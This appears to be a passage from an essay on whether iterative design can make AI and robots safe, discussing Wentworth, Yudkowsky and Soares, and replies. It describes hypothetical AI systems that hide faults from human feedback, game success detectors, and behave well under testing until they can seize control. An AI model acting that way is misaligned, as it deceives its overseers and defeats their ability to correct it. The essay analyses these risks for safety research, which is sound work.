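John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, accepts in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that people solve most technical problems by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. He argues that if this process works for AI, humanity probably survives, so the danger is concentrated in cases where it fails, and safety research should address those. The process could fail because AI abilities grow too quickly for a second attempt, or because a system appears to behave well until it is too late to correct it. Feedback can also hide problems, because when people reward what looks good to them,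 training favours systems whose faults they can't see, such as the robot hand that only seemed to grasp objects.

Wentworth's argument limits what robot experiments can prove, because nearly all of them involve problems in which failures are visible and developers can try again. Another hundred successful cable insertions would provide little evidence about problems without those features. But his argument would hold even if such problems were very rare, so it doesn't show how common they are.

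How well iteration works depends on how fast and accurate the feedback is, and developers can often improve both. A robot maker can't learn by letting its machine hit children, but it can use padded dummies, record near misses and deliberately place obstacles in the robot's path. These substitutes let it learn about some dangerous failures without anyone getting hurt, but they cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. Waymo could have staged tests with school buses before its August release, but it would have needed to suspect that a change in how its cars predict what other road users will do might affect whether they wait for a bus.

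Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can test and correct an AI system only before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, but their methods have to work after that point. The first serious failure would then leave nobody to repair the system, so repair time would no longer matter in the exposure calculation. The system's behaviour might also change once it had that power. A system that wanted to seize control would have little reason to try while it expected to fail, so its good behaviour beforehand might not show what it would do later.

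One reply is that progress may be gradual. The last system too weak to cause a catastrophe would then closely resemble the first one strong enough, so much of what developers learned from the weaker system would still apply. Smaller failures might also come first, such as systems that tried to seize control too early. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that people needn't give a system important powers until it has proved itself with lesser ones, and Christiano's saving throws allow for mistakes in any single safeguard. If these replies are right, warnings are more likely. But they don't fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because a system that could recognise which powers matter could pass all the earlier tests and misbehave only when it had the powers it needed.

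Today's robot policies provide almost no evidence about this last possibility. A policy that exploits its success detector does so because training rewarded that behavior, and nothing suggests that a shirt-folding robot behaves well to gain its developers' trust. The distribution shifts these robots face come from unfamiliar lighting, floors and containers, and don't depend on what the policy can work out about its situation.

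The objection about second tries applies to robots in a more limited way. If a robot drops a pan of boiling water on someone, no update can undo the harm, but its makers can still retrain it to protect the next person. Feedback can therefore make a fleet safer over time, but it doesn't protect the people who are hurt first. We shouldn't judge whether that is acceptable by the average failure rate alone, because the people who bear the early risk, such as children crossing in front of a school bus, often didn't choose to use the robot.
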